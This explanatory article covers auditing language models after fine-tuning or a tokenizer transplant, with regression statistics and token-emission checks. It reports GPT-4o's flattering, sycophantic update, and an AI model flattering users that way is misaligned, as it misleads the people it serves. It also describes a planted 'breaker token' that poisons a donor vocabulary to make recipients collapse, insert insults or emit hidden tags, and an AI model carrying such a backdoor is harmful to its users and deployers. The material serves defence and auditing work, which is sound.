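# Auditing the behaviour of a language model after fine-tuning or a tokenizer transplant

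## Modified models and what an auditor compares

An open-weight language model is one whose maker publishes the trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and change it. Hugging Face (2026), which runs a large public library of such models, reported that it had more than two million public models in 2025 and that its users increasingly make variants of existing ones. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 21% of downloads from that library were of models made by supervised fine-tuning of another model, 16% were of models made by continued pretraining, and 7% were of models that had been modified at least twice.

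Modifying a language model can break something by accident or introduce a behaviour that somebody planted, so anyone about to deploy a modified model has reason to audit it. This mostly means running the original and modified models on the same material and checking whether the differences between them are ordinary. The two modifications covered here are fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new text, and the less familiar tokenizer transplant, which replaces the model's vocabulary with another model's.

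### Swapping a vocabulary

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, has about 128,000 tokens. Each token has its own long row of numbers in a table called the embedding matrix, and the model computes with these rows rather than with letters. To predict the next token, it produces a vector and compares it with a row for every token in the vocabulary. The closer the match, the more probable the token. Some models use the same table for input and output, and others use two.

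Model makers split text into tokens differently. In *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, Goddard and Fernandes Neto (2025) give the example of the number 1234, which becomes four tokens in Qwen's vocabulary (one per digit) and two in Llama 3's ("123" and "4"). A common vocabulary makes it much simpler to use two models together in speculative decoding, where a small model drafts text for a larger one to check, and in distillation, where a small model learns from a larger one's token probabilities. The documentation of Arcee's *mergekit*, a toolkit for combining models, recommends its transplant program for these two uses. A transplant can also help adapt existing models to another language, and Corrêa, Sen and colleagues (2026) used one for Portuguese in *Tucano 2 Cool*.

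The model that receives the vocabulary is the recipient, and the model that supplies it is the donor. The recipient keeps its own row for each token that both vocabularies contain, but it needs new rows for the tokens that only the donor has. When Goddard and Fernandes Neto gave Llama 3's vocabulary to a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, the two vocabularies shared about 71,000 tokens, which left well over 50,000 without a row. The donor's rows cannot be copied unchanged, because each model arranges its numbers in its own way and the rows may not even have the same length.

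Their solution describes each missing token in terms of shared ones. Write $d_t$ for the donor's row for token $t$ and $r_t$ for the recipient's. The program looks for a small set $A$ of shared tokens, with a weight $\alpha_j$ for each, such that

$$d_t \approx \sum_{j \in A} \alpha_j\, d_j .$$

It builds the set greedily. It picks the shared token whose row best matches $d_t$, fits a weight, looks at what remains unexplained, picks the shared token that best matches the remainder, refits all the weights, and continues until it has $k$ tokens. This procedure is called orthogonal matching pursuit, and its inventors' successors in this field recommend $k = 64$. With $k = 8$, the Portuguese token "várias" (several) comes out as roughly 0.21 of "varias", 0.16 of "varios", 0.15 of "diversas" and smaller amounts of five others, one of them negative. The program then applies the same weights to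 the recipient's rows for the same shared tokens:

$$r_t = \sum_{j \in A} \alpha_j\, r_j .$$

The method transfers only the weights from one model to the other and involves no training. With $k = 32$, Goddard and Fernandes Neto rebuilt about 41,000 rows in 74 seconds on a single graphics processor.

The method assumes that the two tables have nearly the same shape, so that a mixture that lands near "várias" in the donor lands near the same meaning in the recipient. Goddard and Fernandes Neto offer evidence that this tends to hold but say they do not prove it. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) describes one of the simpler ways to fill the gaps, which is to cut each new token into pieces with the recipient's old tokenizer and average the rows of the pieces. That method never reads the donor's rows, so an altered donor row cannot affect the recipient.

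### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen body of text, such as medical questions or customer-service dialogues. Full fine-tuning can change every parameter. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, needs far fewer computing resources because it freezes the existing weights and trains a small added set. For a weight matrix $W$, it learns two thin matrices $A$ and $B$ and uses $W + sBA$ in place of $W$, where $s$ is a fixed scale. The rank is the inner dimension of the product $BA$. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, rank 16 means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. People usually share the added set as a separate file, called an adapter. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (2026) examined the configuration files of public adapters for seven widely used models and found that 40.8% of the adapters had rank 16. A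 fine-tuned model normally keeps its vocabulary, so text splits into the same tokens before and after fine-tuning, which makes the auditor's job easier in one respect.

### Scoring a text and writing one

The oldest way to compare two language models is to measure how well each predicts an existing text. At every position the model assigns a probability $p$ to the token that comes next, and the log loss at that position is $-\ln p$. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss, and a lower perplexity means better prediction. If a model gives the tokens of a four-token text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.8, the losses are 0.69, 1.39, 2.30 and 0.22, their average is 1.15, and the perplexity is $e^{1.15}$, or about 3.2. The model predicts this text about as well as if it were choosing among 3.2 equally likely tokens at each position.

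Perplexity is calculated from the average log loss per token, so it depends on how many tokens the text is split into. A passage with a total log loss of 4 has a perplexity of 2.7 if it is split into four tokens and 7.4 if it is split into two, even though the passage is equally probable in both cases. Per-token perplexities from before and after a tokenizer transplant are therefore not comparable. Researchers instead divide the total log loss by the number of words or bytes. Dividing by bytes gives a related measure called bits per byte.

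This kind of scoring is called teacher-forced evaluation. Whatever the model predicts at one position, it makes the next prediction from the correct text. In free generation, the model writes the continuation itself, and each token it picks becomes part of the input for later predictions. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) notes that researchers on generative models have long known that a model with good likelihood scores can write poor samples, and vice versa.

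A modification can barely change a model's perplexity but noticeably change the text it generates. Suppose it gives one unwanted token a probability of 1% at every position, taken proportionally from all other tokens. In a teacher-forced test on ordinary text, each correct token keeps 99% of its former probability, so perplexity rises by a factor of 1/0.99, or about 1%, which hardly anyone would notice. But if the model writes 256 tokens, sampling each from its probabilities, the unwanted token has a 92% chance ($1 - 0.99^{256}$) of appearing at least once. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, it would almost never appear.

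Some researchers use a hybrid that readers can mistake for either measure. They let one model write text and have another compute its perplexity, as *K-Forcing* (2026) does with GPT-2 Large as the scorer. A low score on this hybrid doesn't necessarily mean the writing is good. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) reports that crude programs producing word lists or repeating loops matched or beat trained models of one type on this score combined with a simple measure of word variety. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a continuation made of repetitions was among the lowest-perplexity samples in a small set. An auditor who reads "perplexity was normal" needs to know who or what wrote the scored text.

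### A token that is silent in the donor

An attacker can exploit the transplant's assumption about matching shapes. *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single added vocabulary row can be inactive in the donor but active in the recipient. The attacker in the paper can edit the donor's tokenizer and append one row to its embedding tables, but cannot change the donor's other weights, the recipient or the transplant program. The attacker chooses the row so that the donor almost never produces the new token. When the transplant applies the same mixing weights to the recipient's rows, it produces a vector that matches what the recipient computes in a great many contexts. Liu and colleagues call this a breaker token, though "planted token" is a plainer name. Testing only the donor does not reveal the fault, because the transplant creates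 it.

They tried the method on all 20 ordered pairs of five small models, with 256 prompts from each of three sets (general instructions, reading comprehension, school mathematics). In 10 pairs, the planted token appeared in at least half of the recipient's answers on one of the sets, while the donor produced it in at most 5% of its answers on any set. In three pairs, the recipient produced it in every mathematics answer and the donor in none. In two pairs, the token never appeared in the recipient's answers. A row of random numbers had no effect in the two pairs where they tried one, so the effect comes from the design of the row rather than the mere presence of a new token.

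The attacker also decides what text the token stands for, and Liu and colleagues describe three outcomes. The output can collapse, as when a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters answered an ordinary instruction with only the planted token, repeated 256 times. Unwanted words can appear in otherwise readable text, such as an insult in the middle of a worked arithmetic problem. The token can also add a hidden tag that would let the attacker recognise which deployed systems had used the doctored vocabulary. In one example, a fluent answer about North Sea oil and Scottish independence ended with "[WM-8472]", though the tag could also consist of invisible characters.

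How often the token appears varies by pair, which limits the possible outcomes. In one pair it made up all of the generated text, which can only be a collapse. In another it appeared in about two thirds of the answers but made up 9.4% of the tokens, and the text stayed coherent. The researchers planted these tokens themselves in laboratory experiments. *The Trojan in the Vocabulary*, a plain-language account of the work by Liu, Yu and colleagues, says that they did not test the attack against heavy retraining or large-scale auditing and do not claim that it would survive either.

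### Original, clean control, delivered

The simplest audit compares the original model, meaning the recipient before anyone changed it, with the delivered model, which the auditor has to accept or reject. For a transplant this comparison is misleading, because even a transplant without tampering damages the model. In one of the pairs from Liu and colleagues, Qwen2-0.5B's perplexity per word on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, rose from 18.02 to 30.88 after a transplant from a donor with a planted token (Gemma-2-2B). The same transplant from the untouched donor raised it to 30.78, so nearly the whole rise came from the change of vocabulary. The planted token added only 0.10, though it appeared in 23% of answers to general instructions.

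The untampered transplant in that comparison is a clean control, meaning a model modified in the same way from material believed to be sound. Comparing the modified model with the original shows what the modification as a whole has changed, and adding the control shows how much of that change is normal. Liu and colleagues could build a perfect control because they had done the tampering. An auditor has to find a trustworthy copy of the donor, ideally from its first publisher, and repeat the transplant with the same program and settings. If that copy already contains the planted row, the control will too, and comparing the two models won't reveal the tampering. A control for fine-tuning takes more work because it requires training a second model on data the auditor has reason to trust.

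Even a clear difference from the control rarely proves tampering. Liu and colleagues list sharp spikes in perplexity and a systematic increase in repetition loops (output that keeps repeating the same words) as "indicators of compromise". How much more likely such an indicator makes tampering depends on how often untampered models show it too. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of delivered models have been tampered with, and that a perplexity spike appears in 80% of those and 10% of the rest. A model with a spike then has a 7% chance of having been tampered with. If a good clean control cuts the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1%, the chance rises to 45%, which is a reason to investigate but still less than even odds.

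An auditor can reject a model on less evidence than it would take to accuse someone of tampering with it. Liu and colleagues advise blocking deployment after any statistically significant loss of quality, so the auditor does not need to know whether an attack or a botched transplant caused it. This rule does not catch a model that carries a planted token but shows no measurable damage, and auditors disagree about how much to worry about that case. How to audit for it depends on whether tampering affects broad measurements such as perplexity and benchmark scores. If it usually does, auditors should rely mainly on a large set of before-and-after tests. If it often does not, they have to look for the token itself, in the model's output or in the files that came with it.

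## The case for broad regression tests against a baseline

A planted token is one of many things that can go wrong with a modified model. The program that made the model may have a bug, somebody may have chosen bad settings, or the new training text may be poor. An auditor usually cannot know beforehand which of these to look for, so it makes sense to test broadly. The auditor runs one large set of tasks, the regression suite, on both the original and delivered models, and rejects the delivered model if it performs worse, whatever the cause.

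Liu and colleagues recommend starting a post-transplant audit with broad regression tests against a baseline, which they call "a smoke alarm for broad capability collapse". Their suite covers instruction following, factual questions and reasoning, and the auditor also watches for perplexity spikes and repetition loops. They expect a transplant to shift the results somewhat, but say a successful one leaves the model's basic ability to follow instructions intact.

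An auditor who had never heard of planted tokens could run all of these tests with free software. The tests would also find accidental faults, which are presumably much more common than sabotage. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) describes one such fault, found while measuring the damage from quantization, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits to save memory. A quantized Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 18% on the paper's test suite, compared with 57% for the original. The score fell much less when the same files were run in other software, so most of the drop apparently came from a bug in vLLM, the program first used to run the model.

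Much of the recent work on before-and-after testing concerns quantization rather than tokenizer transplants or fine-tuning. The same statistical methods apply to any modification, but the typical sizes of the changes may differ.

### Building the baseline

The baseline is the original model's recorded answers and scores on the suite. A task belongs in the suite only if the original scores high enough for a drop to be noticeable. If the original gets 3% of the items right, the score can fall by only 3 points, however badly the model is damaged. On a multiple-choice test with four options, the floor is about 25%, the score expected from guessing. If the original scores 99%, the items are probably so easy that a moderately damaged model would still get them right. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union,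 gives the same advice about difficulty in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). A very low score can also result from a scoring error. Kübler and colleagues left the MATH benchmark out of their tests of the 70-billion-parameter model because a parsing mismatch had put even the original's score close to zero.

In 2026 an auditor can build a test suite from existing software and benchmarks. The LM Evaluation Harness, an open-source program, runs many public benchmarks and can record the result for every item. Kübler and colleagues used it to run six benchmarks, with 25,282 items in total, from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models. IFEval tests instruction following with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum length. MMLU-Pro and GPQA ask multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard,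 MATH and MuSR test reasoning. The International Network also names Inspect and Moonshot, two evaluation programs that include many benchmarks.

Those six benchmarks may be too hard for very small models. A model with half a billion parameters, like the smallest that Liu and colleagues attacked, may score no better than chance on GPQA. An auditor would probably learn more about such a model from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, or HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible ending to a short passage.

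Public benchmarks can also mislead when a model has been fine-tuned, because the training data may have included the benchmark questions, by accident or on purpose. The resulting gain can hide a real loss. The International Network recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce this risk. A private test set can also be closer to the model's intended job. For regulated software, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a small, fixed test suite built from core workflows and known failures. Users would rerun it whenever the model version or prompt template changes, checking for new factual errors or weakened refusals without requiring the outputs to match word for word.

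Everything except the model should stay the same between the two runs, including the prompts, the decoding settings, the software versions and the chat template, which is the fixed text that marks where each speaker's turn begins. After a transplant, the template may have to change because the new vocabulary has different marker tokens. The auditor should then check how much of any difference between the runs comes from the template. The scoring rule should also stay the same. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, rescored the same outputs with a different rule for extracting the final answer, and the model's GSM8K score rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

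The purpose of a regression audit is to find out whether the delivered model can replace the original as people actually use it, so the conditions should stay fixed even if they suit one of the models slightly better. Adapting prompts to each model can be justified when the aim is instead to find the best it can do, as the International Network points out.

### Running the original twice

The original model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even with everything frozen and greedy decoding switched on. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that in fast software, the order depends partly on which other requests it is processing at the same time. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a difference in the last digits can change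 which one is chosen, and in free generation everything after that token may differ as well. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports the same effect from changing the type or number of graphics processors.

Results can vary enough between runs of an unchanged model to matter. When Kübler and colleagues ran an unmodified Llama model with 8 billion parameters twice with the same command, 1.31% of the items changed between right and wrong, or about 330 of the 25,282. Different serving software or hardware raised this to between 2.4% and 2.8%. Overall accuracy hardly moved, because the changes went both ways, but the change of hardware raised accuracy on MuSR by 0.53 points. For reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps, Kübler and colleagues cite earlier measurements of accuracy differences of up to 9% from changes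 that should make no difference.

The auditor runs the original model at least twice before testing anything else. If the delivered model will run on different hardware or a newer software version, the second run of the original should too. Otherwise the baseline will understate the noise.

Teacher-forced scoring is much steadier because the text is fixed. *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* (2026) measured its noise with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 768-token passages. Runs that used different low-level routines differed by about 0.2 nats (units of natural-log loss) per passage, or less than 0.0003 per token. Runs that used the same routines were bit-for-bit identical. Rounding noise is therefore unlikely to explain a visible rise in perplexity, though a change of vocabulary can.

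### Counting the items that changed

Suppose the suite has 1,000 items. The original gets 700 right and the delivered model gets 675, so accuracy has fallen from 70.0% to 67.5%. The auditor wants to know whether luck could explain the difference, and the two totals alone are not enough to tell. The item-by-item results are:

| | Delivered model right | Delivered model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 640 | 60 |
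| Original wrong | 35 | 265 |

The two models agree on 905 items, and these don't help to show which model is better. On the other 95, the delivered model lost 60 and gained 35. If the modification did no net harm, each of those 95 items was as likely to go one way as the other, like a toss of a fair coin. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, measures how far the split is from even. With $b$ for the losses and $c$ for the gains,

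$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(60-35)^2}{95} \approx 6.6 ,$$

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.01. In other words, if there were no real difference, a split at least this uneven would turn up about once in a hundred audits.

An auditor who treats the two runs as independent gets a p-value of about 0.23 from the same data and would probably approve the model. That calculation allows for one model getting easier questions by chance, which can't happen here because both models had the same questions. This roughly doubles the standard error of the difference, from 1.0 to 2.1 percentage points.

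Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided version of the test, since someone checking for damage cares only about losses. They calculate directly that 95 fair coin tosses would give 60 or more heads about 0.7% of the time. The test needs the result for each item, so an auditor who has kept only the total scores cannot run it.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) argues that evaluations are experiments and that people should analyse them with the methods other sciences use. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows the benefit on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For a model that solves about half of them, an unpaired comparison can detect only differences of 11 points or more. Pairing the items lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many sampled answers per item lowers it to between 2 and 4. Averaging removes the randomness in the model's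 answers but not the randomness in which questions were chosen for the benchmark.

### Same score, different answers

If 60 of the 1,000 items had been losses and 60 had been gains, the score would have stayed at 70.0% and the test would have found no difference, although 12% of the items had changed. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) calls such changes "flips" and reports them throughout its tests of quantized models. Accuracy stayed within 2 points of the original in most cases, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

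Gains and losses can balance, even though there are more ways to be wrong than right, because a model's wrong answers change more easily. Dutta and colleagues trace this to the model's confidence. When the model answers correctly, it usually gives that answer a much higher probability than the alternatives, so a small disturbance doesn't change its choice. The margin tends to be smaller when it answers incorrectly. In one 4-bit version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, 5.0% of the originally right answers on MMLU (an older and easier relative of MMLU-Pro) changed, compared with 13.2% of the wrong ones. Some of the changed wrong answers became right, and these roughly made up for the losses. Average perplexity can hide changes in the same way, because better predictions of some tokens cancel out worse predictions of others.

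Singh checked how common this is in published results, using 1,707 comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on a single task. The median share of items that flipped was 12%, about five times the median change in accuracy. In 145 comparisons the two models had identical scores, but in 128 of those some answers had still flipped. In the most extreme of these, a test of 198 items, 17% went from right to wrong and 17% from wrong to right.

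Dutta and colleagues want evaluators to report flips alongside accuracy, and found that models with many flips also wrote noticeably worse answers in conversation. Kübler and colleagues reply that flips occur even in an unmodified model, so a fixed limit on them will raise false alarms. In their tests of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one compressed version flipped 8.7% of the items with no loss of accuracy, while another flipped 9.0% and was clearly worse.

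For an audit, which side of the disagreement is right seems to depend on what the modification was for. Fine-tuning is supposed to change the model's answers, so a high flip count is not worrying in itself. A transplant is supposed to replace the vocabulary without changing the model's abilities, so a delivered model that flips many more answers than the clean control deserves a closer look even if its score has held up. Dutta and colleagues also recommend Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two models' token probabilities are. It works well after most fine-tuning, but after a transplant the two models' probabilities cover different tokens, so an auditor can't compare them directly.

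### How much loss to tolerate

Running several benchmarks raises the chance of a false alarm. If six independent tests each have a 5% chance of flagging a model that has not regressed, the chance that at least one flags it is 26%. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which here means requiring a p-value below about 0.008. This makes small losses harder to detect, especially if they are spread over all the tasks.

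Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to combine the benchmarks. An auditor can pool all the items and run one paired test, which works best when the damage is widespread. The auditor can instead take the worst-looking benchmark and simulate how often an undamaged model would have one that bad, which is better when the damage may be confined to one task. Fisher's method, which combines the p-values of the separate benchmarks, falls between the two. For one compressed Llama model, the pooled p-value was 0.21, but the other two methods gave about 0.013. Flagging a model when any of the three methods gives a p-value below 0.05 can raise the false-alarm rate to at most 15%, though in simulations the rate was usually lower.

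A significance test alone is still a poor blocking rule, because the outcome depends on how many items the auditor ran. If the earlier example had only 200 items, with 12 losses and 7 gains, accuracy would again fall by 2.5 points, but the p-value would be about 0.25 and the model would pass. Anyone who wants a model to pass could therefore run fewer items. With a very large suite, even a drop that few users would notice can be significant. Kübler and colleagues got a significant result for a drop of 0.3 points in a 70-billion-parameter model.

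The auditor can instead decide before testing how large a loss is acceptable, and approve the model only if the data rule out a larger one. In the 1,000-item example, a 90% confidence interval for the loss runs from 0.9 to 4.1 points. The model would therefore fail if the limit were 2 points but pass if it were 5, even though the loss is statistically significant. In the 200-item version, the interval runs from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of about 6, so the model fails under either limit. Under this rule, too little data counts against the model, which seems right when deciding whether to deploy it.

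Singh works out how many items such a test needs. If a share $p_d$ of the items flips and the tolerated loss is $m$, the number is

$$n = \left(\frac{2.49}{m}\right)^2 p_d ,$$

which gives a model with no true loss an 80% chance of passing. With 9.5% of items flipping and a tolerated loss of 2 points, $n$ is about 1,470. The table gives Singh's figures for typical compressed models at the same tolerance. The row for MMLU-Pro rests on only five comparisons.

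| Benchmark | Median share of items that flip | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 3.4% | 519 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 4.4% | 681 |
| GPQA | 4.8% | 749 |
| MMLU-Pro | 5.3% | 827 |
| GSM8K | 7.7% | 1,184 |
| MMLU | 14.0% | 2,164 |

Halving the tolerated loss quadruples the number of test items needed. A transplant may flip more answers than quantization does, so an auditor should measure the flip rate on the models at hand before relying on these numbers. Most published tests are too small even for quantization. In about 70% of Singh's comparisons, the data neither showed a loss nor ruled out a difference of 2 points. None of the 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original came with a tolerated loss stated in advance.

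Large suites cost money to run, and Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping the items that never flip between right and wrong. They ran the unmodified model ten times on MMLU-Pro with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and the result was always right or always wrong for 5,604 of the 12,032 items. The remaining items included 86% of the flips that a 4-bit version later produced. Dropping the stable items makes sense when testing for ordinary damage, which mostly affects close calls. It is riskier in an audit for tampering, because a planted behaviour could just as well disrupt answers that the original model gave consistently.

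Setting a tolerated loss in advance would also resolve a tension in the advice from Liu and colleagues. They say that any significant loss should block deployment, but their policy for handling alarms says that minor shifts may be an acceptable result of a transplant and calls only for a rerun with different settings. If the model's abilities collapse and the collapse persists under greedy decoding, they recommend discarding the donor's files and starting again from a trusted source or with another transplant method. They don't say how large a shift can be and still count as minor. Choosing that limit in advance would also stop the auditor from changing it after seeing the results. The alarms for perplexity and loops need limits set in advance too, because Liu and colleagues give no thresholds for them. Whether an answer ends in a loop is a yes-or-no result for each prompt, so the paired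 test also works for loops.

*Alteron* (2026) describes a small working example of such a rule for text classifiers. Its makers stored the test set with a digital fingerprint so that any change could be detected, fixed the thresholds beforehand, and compared four successive versions of a model. They flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release.

### Releases that passed their tests

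Large AI developers run suites like these before every release, and some have published accounts of problems the tests missed. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the testing before release. The standard evaluations, which included mathematics, coding and chat, generally looked good, as did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive results. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the numbers looked good.

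The update involved further training, so this case is close to what an auditor of a fine-tuned model faces. More mathematics questions would not have helped, because a regression suite covers only what somebody thought to include, and nobody had included this behaviour.

A case from Anthropic in April 2026 gives more support to broad testing. The company had instructed the model in Claude Code, its programming assistant, to keep its text short. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. After users complained about quality, engineers removed lines of the instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for two versions of the model. They withdrew the instruction four days after its release. The fault was in the instructions rather than the model's weights, but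 the broader tests did reveal it. Anthropic now plans to run a broad suite for every such change to the instructions.

The company's problems in August and September 2025 are harder to blame on a narrow test suite. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces a decline in Claude's answers to three bugs in the systems that run the model. One bug sent some requests to the wrong servers, which an audit of a downloaded model would never encounter. Another is much closer to a planted token. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that didn't fit the context, so a question asked in English could get an answer with a Thai greeting in the middle. The company's evaluations missed the decline, partly, Anthropic says, because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A benchmark that checks only the final result will pass an answer that contains a stray word but reaches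 the right result. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and added a test to its release process that checks the output directly for unexpected characters.

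## The case for searching for the specific outputs that changed

Anthropic's new test for unexpected characters checks for one kind of change in a model's output. An auditor can extend the idea to the whole vocabulary by finding the words that the delivered model uses more than the original did and asking whether the modification explains them. The reason to do this is that a planted token is a very narrow change, which an average over thousands of benchmark questions can hide.

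*TIDE* (2026) breaks benchmark scores down by skill. In one example, two undamaged models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, scored 85.2% and 86.2% on MMLU-Pro, but 61.9% and 81.0% on its questions about anatomical structure. The latter two scores match 13 and 17 correct answers out of 21, so the gap may be only four questions. It is also the widest gap among many skills, so chance probably exaggerates it. A search through single tokens has the same weakness and involves far more candidates.

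Programmers who review an update to a large program read only the lines that changed. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) recommends the same approach for language models and suggests that it might have caught the sycophancy in GPT-4o, for which OpenAI had no test. The tool compares the models' internal features, and one comparison can produce thousands of differences, though few of them may matter.

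### Sequence emission rate

The sequence emission rate (SER) of a token is the share of generated answers that contain it, so an answer that repeats the token 200 times counts the same as one that includes it once. Liu and colleagues estimate the rate from 256 prompts per set, generating one answer of up to 256 tokens for each prompt. They sample at temperature 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and with a top-p of 0.9, which limits each choice to the most probable tokens that together hold 90% of the probability.

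If 64 of the 256 answers contain the token, the estimate is 25%, with a 95% interval from about 20% to 31%. If none of them does, the true rate could still be above zero. Liu and colleagues use the Wilson interval, whose upper end for no hits in $n$ answers is

$$\frac{1.96^2}{n + 1.96^2} = \frac{3.84}{259.84} \approx 1.5\% .$$

At a rate of 1.5%, a service that writes 100,000 answers a day would produce the token in 1,500 of them. The auditor would need about 3,800 answers, none containing the token, to bring the upper end of the interval down to 0.1%.

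The result also depends on the decoding settings. With a top-p of 0.9, a token with a probability of 1% can never appear at a position where likelier tokens already account for 90%. An auditor should therefore use the settings the model will run with, and probably repeat the test without the cut-off in case someone later changes them. The choice of prompts also matters, because a token can be common in mathematics answers and rare elsewhere. Liu and colleagues therefore also report the highest rate across their three prompt sets.

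### Ranking, near-empty prompts and temperature

The second stage of the audit that Liu and colleagues recommend, after the regression suite, is to compute the SER of every vocabulary item before and after the transplant and rank the items by the difference:

$$\Delta_{\text{SER}}(t) = \text{SER}_{\text{post}}(t) - \text{SER}_{\text{pre}}(t) .$$

The subtraction removes words that the original model already used heavily. Liu and colleagues expect a clean transplant to produce small changes spread over synonyms and related words, and a planted token to rise sharply, alone or in a tight cluster, in places where it makes no sense. The ranking shows whether a rise is concentrated, but someone has to read the answers to see whether the word fits.

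Next, the auditor gives the model a prompt with almost no content, such as a single space or a stock opening phrase. A healthy model should favour common words and ordinary sentence openings. If a rare token dominates instead, the prompt can't be the reason, so the cause is more likely the token's row in the embedding table. This test works well for finding planted tokens because they are designed to fit almost any context.

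*Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) reports that pretrained models tend to give high probabilities to words like "the" and "a", and that fine-tuning usually lowers these in favour of more relevant tokens. A healthy fine-tuned model may therefore fail a test that expects only stop-words in response to near-empty prompts. It is safer to compare its responses with those of the original model and the clean control.

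Liu and colleagues also suggest repeating the tests at temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1.0. They regard a token as suspicious if it stays among the top candidates across unrelated prompts and different decoding settings. Varying the prompts is more informative than varying the temperature, because dividing every token's score by the temperature doesn't change how the tokens rank after a given text. Changing the temperature does show how strong the preference for a token is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the top-ranked token, so a token that appears in the output must have ranked first at some point, while one that appears only at 1.0 may never have ranked first.

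The same alarm policy applies to these results and to the regression suite. Diffuse changes in token probabilities fall under Level 1, like minor losses of quality, and require only a rerun. "Magnet tokens" that dominate the output across varied prompts fall under Level 2, like a lasting collapse, and the auditor should quarantine the transplanted files and discard the donor's. A token that appears in 3% of answers fits neither level, although a hidden tag for recognising deployed systems could work at that rate. Liu and colleagues say in their plain-language account that they did not fully evaluate the defences they suggest, which include checking newly added rows at the time of the transplant.

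### An upper limit on the rate

Free generation reveals a token only when the model happens to pick it. The model's probabilities contain more information, and Liu and colleagues use them to derive an upper limit on SER. The auditor runs the delivered model on test prompts, reads off the probability of the new token, and counts how often it reaches a threshold $q$. If this happens at a share $d$ of the positions or more, the auditor rejects the token. For a token that passes,

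$$\text{SER} \le 1 - (1-q)^T + dT ,$$

where $T$ is the length of an answer in tokens.

The first part covers ordinary positions, where the token's probability is below $q$. The chance of seeing it there at least once is at most $1-(1-q)^T$, by the same calculation that gave 92% for a token with probability 1%. The second part covers exceptional positions, where the token's probability is $q$ or higher. Each position is exceptional with probability at most $d$, so the chance that an answer contains any is at most $dT$. The formula uses the worst case, in which the token appears in every such answer.

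With $T = 256$ and both $q$ and $d$ at 0.00001, each part is about 0.26%, so the limit is about 0.5%. But it is hard to show that $d$ is that small. A common rule of thumb, slightly less cautious than the Wilson interval, is that if an event never occurs in $n$ independent trials, its rate is below $3/n$ with 95% confidence. The table applies this rule with the same $q$ and $T$.

| Positions tested, none reaching $q$ | Upper limit on $d$ | Upper limit on SER |
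|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.001 | 25.9% |
| 30,000 | 0.0001 | 2.8% |
| 300,000 | 0.00001 | 0.5% |

Neighbouring positions in a text are not independent, so the real requirement is higher. That requirement is also for only one token, and to have 95% confidence in the results for 50,000 new tokens together, the auditor would need about 1.4 million positions. By the same rule of thumb, 600 generated answers without a hit would also put one token's rate below 0.5%. Working with probabilities is faster, because a model can score all the positions of an existing text at once but has to write an answer token by token.

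A bigger problem is that useful tokens would fail. If a model assigned equal probability to each of its 128,000 tokens, that probability would be about 0.000008, only just under the threshold. Any new token that the model uses will exceed 0.00001 at many positions, so failing the check is weak evidence of tampering. Passing it shows that the model is very unlikely to output the token, which is helpful for a row that nobody expects to see in use, such as a spare entry or a word in a script that the users don't write.

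The limit also depends on exceptional positions being no more common in real use than in the test. This must be true at every point in an answer, including after text the model has written itself. A test on encyclopedia articles would not support this assumption for a mathematics tutor. The guarantee is for sampling at temperature 1, and a higher temperature would make unlikely tokens more common.

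### Innocent words at the top of the list

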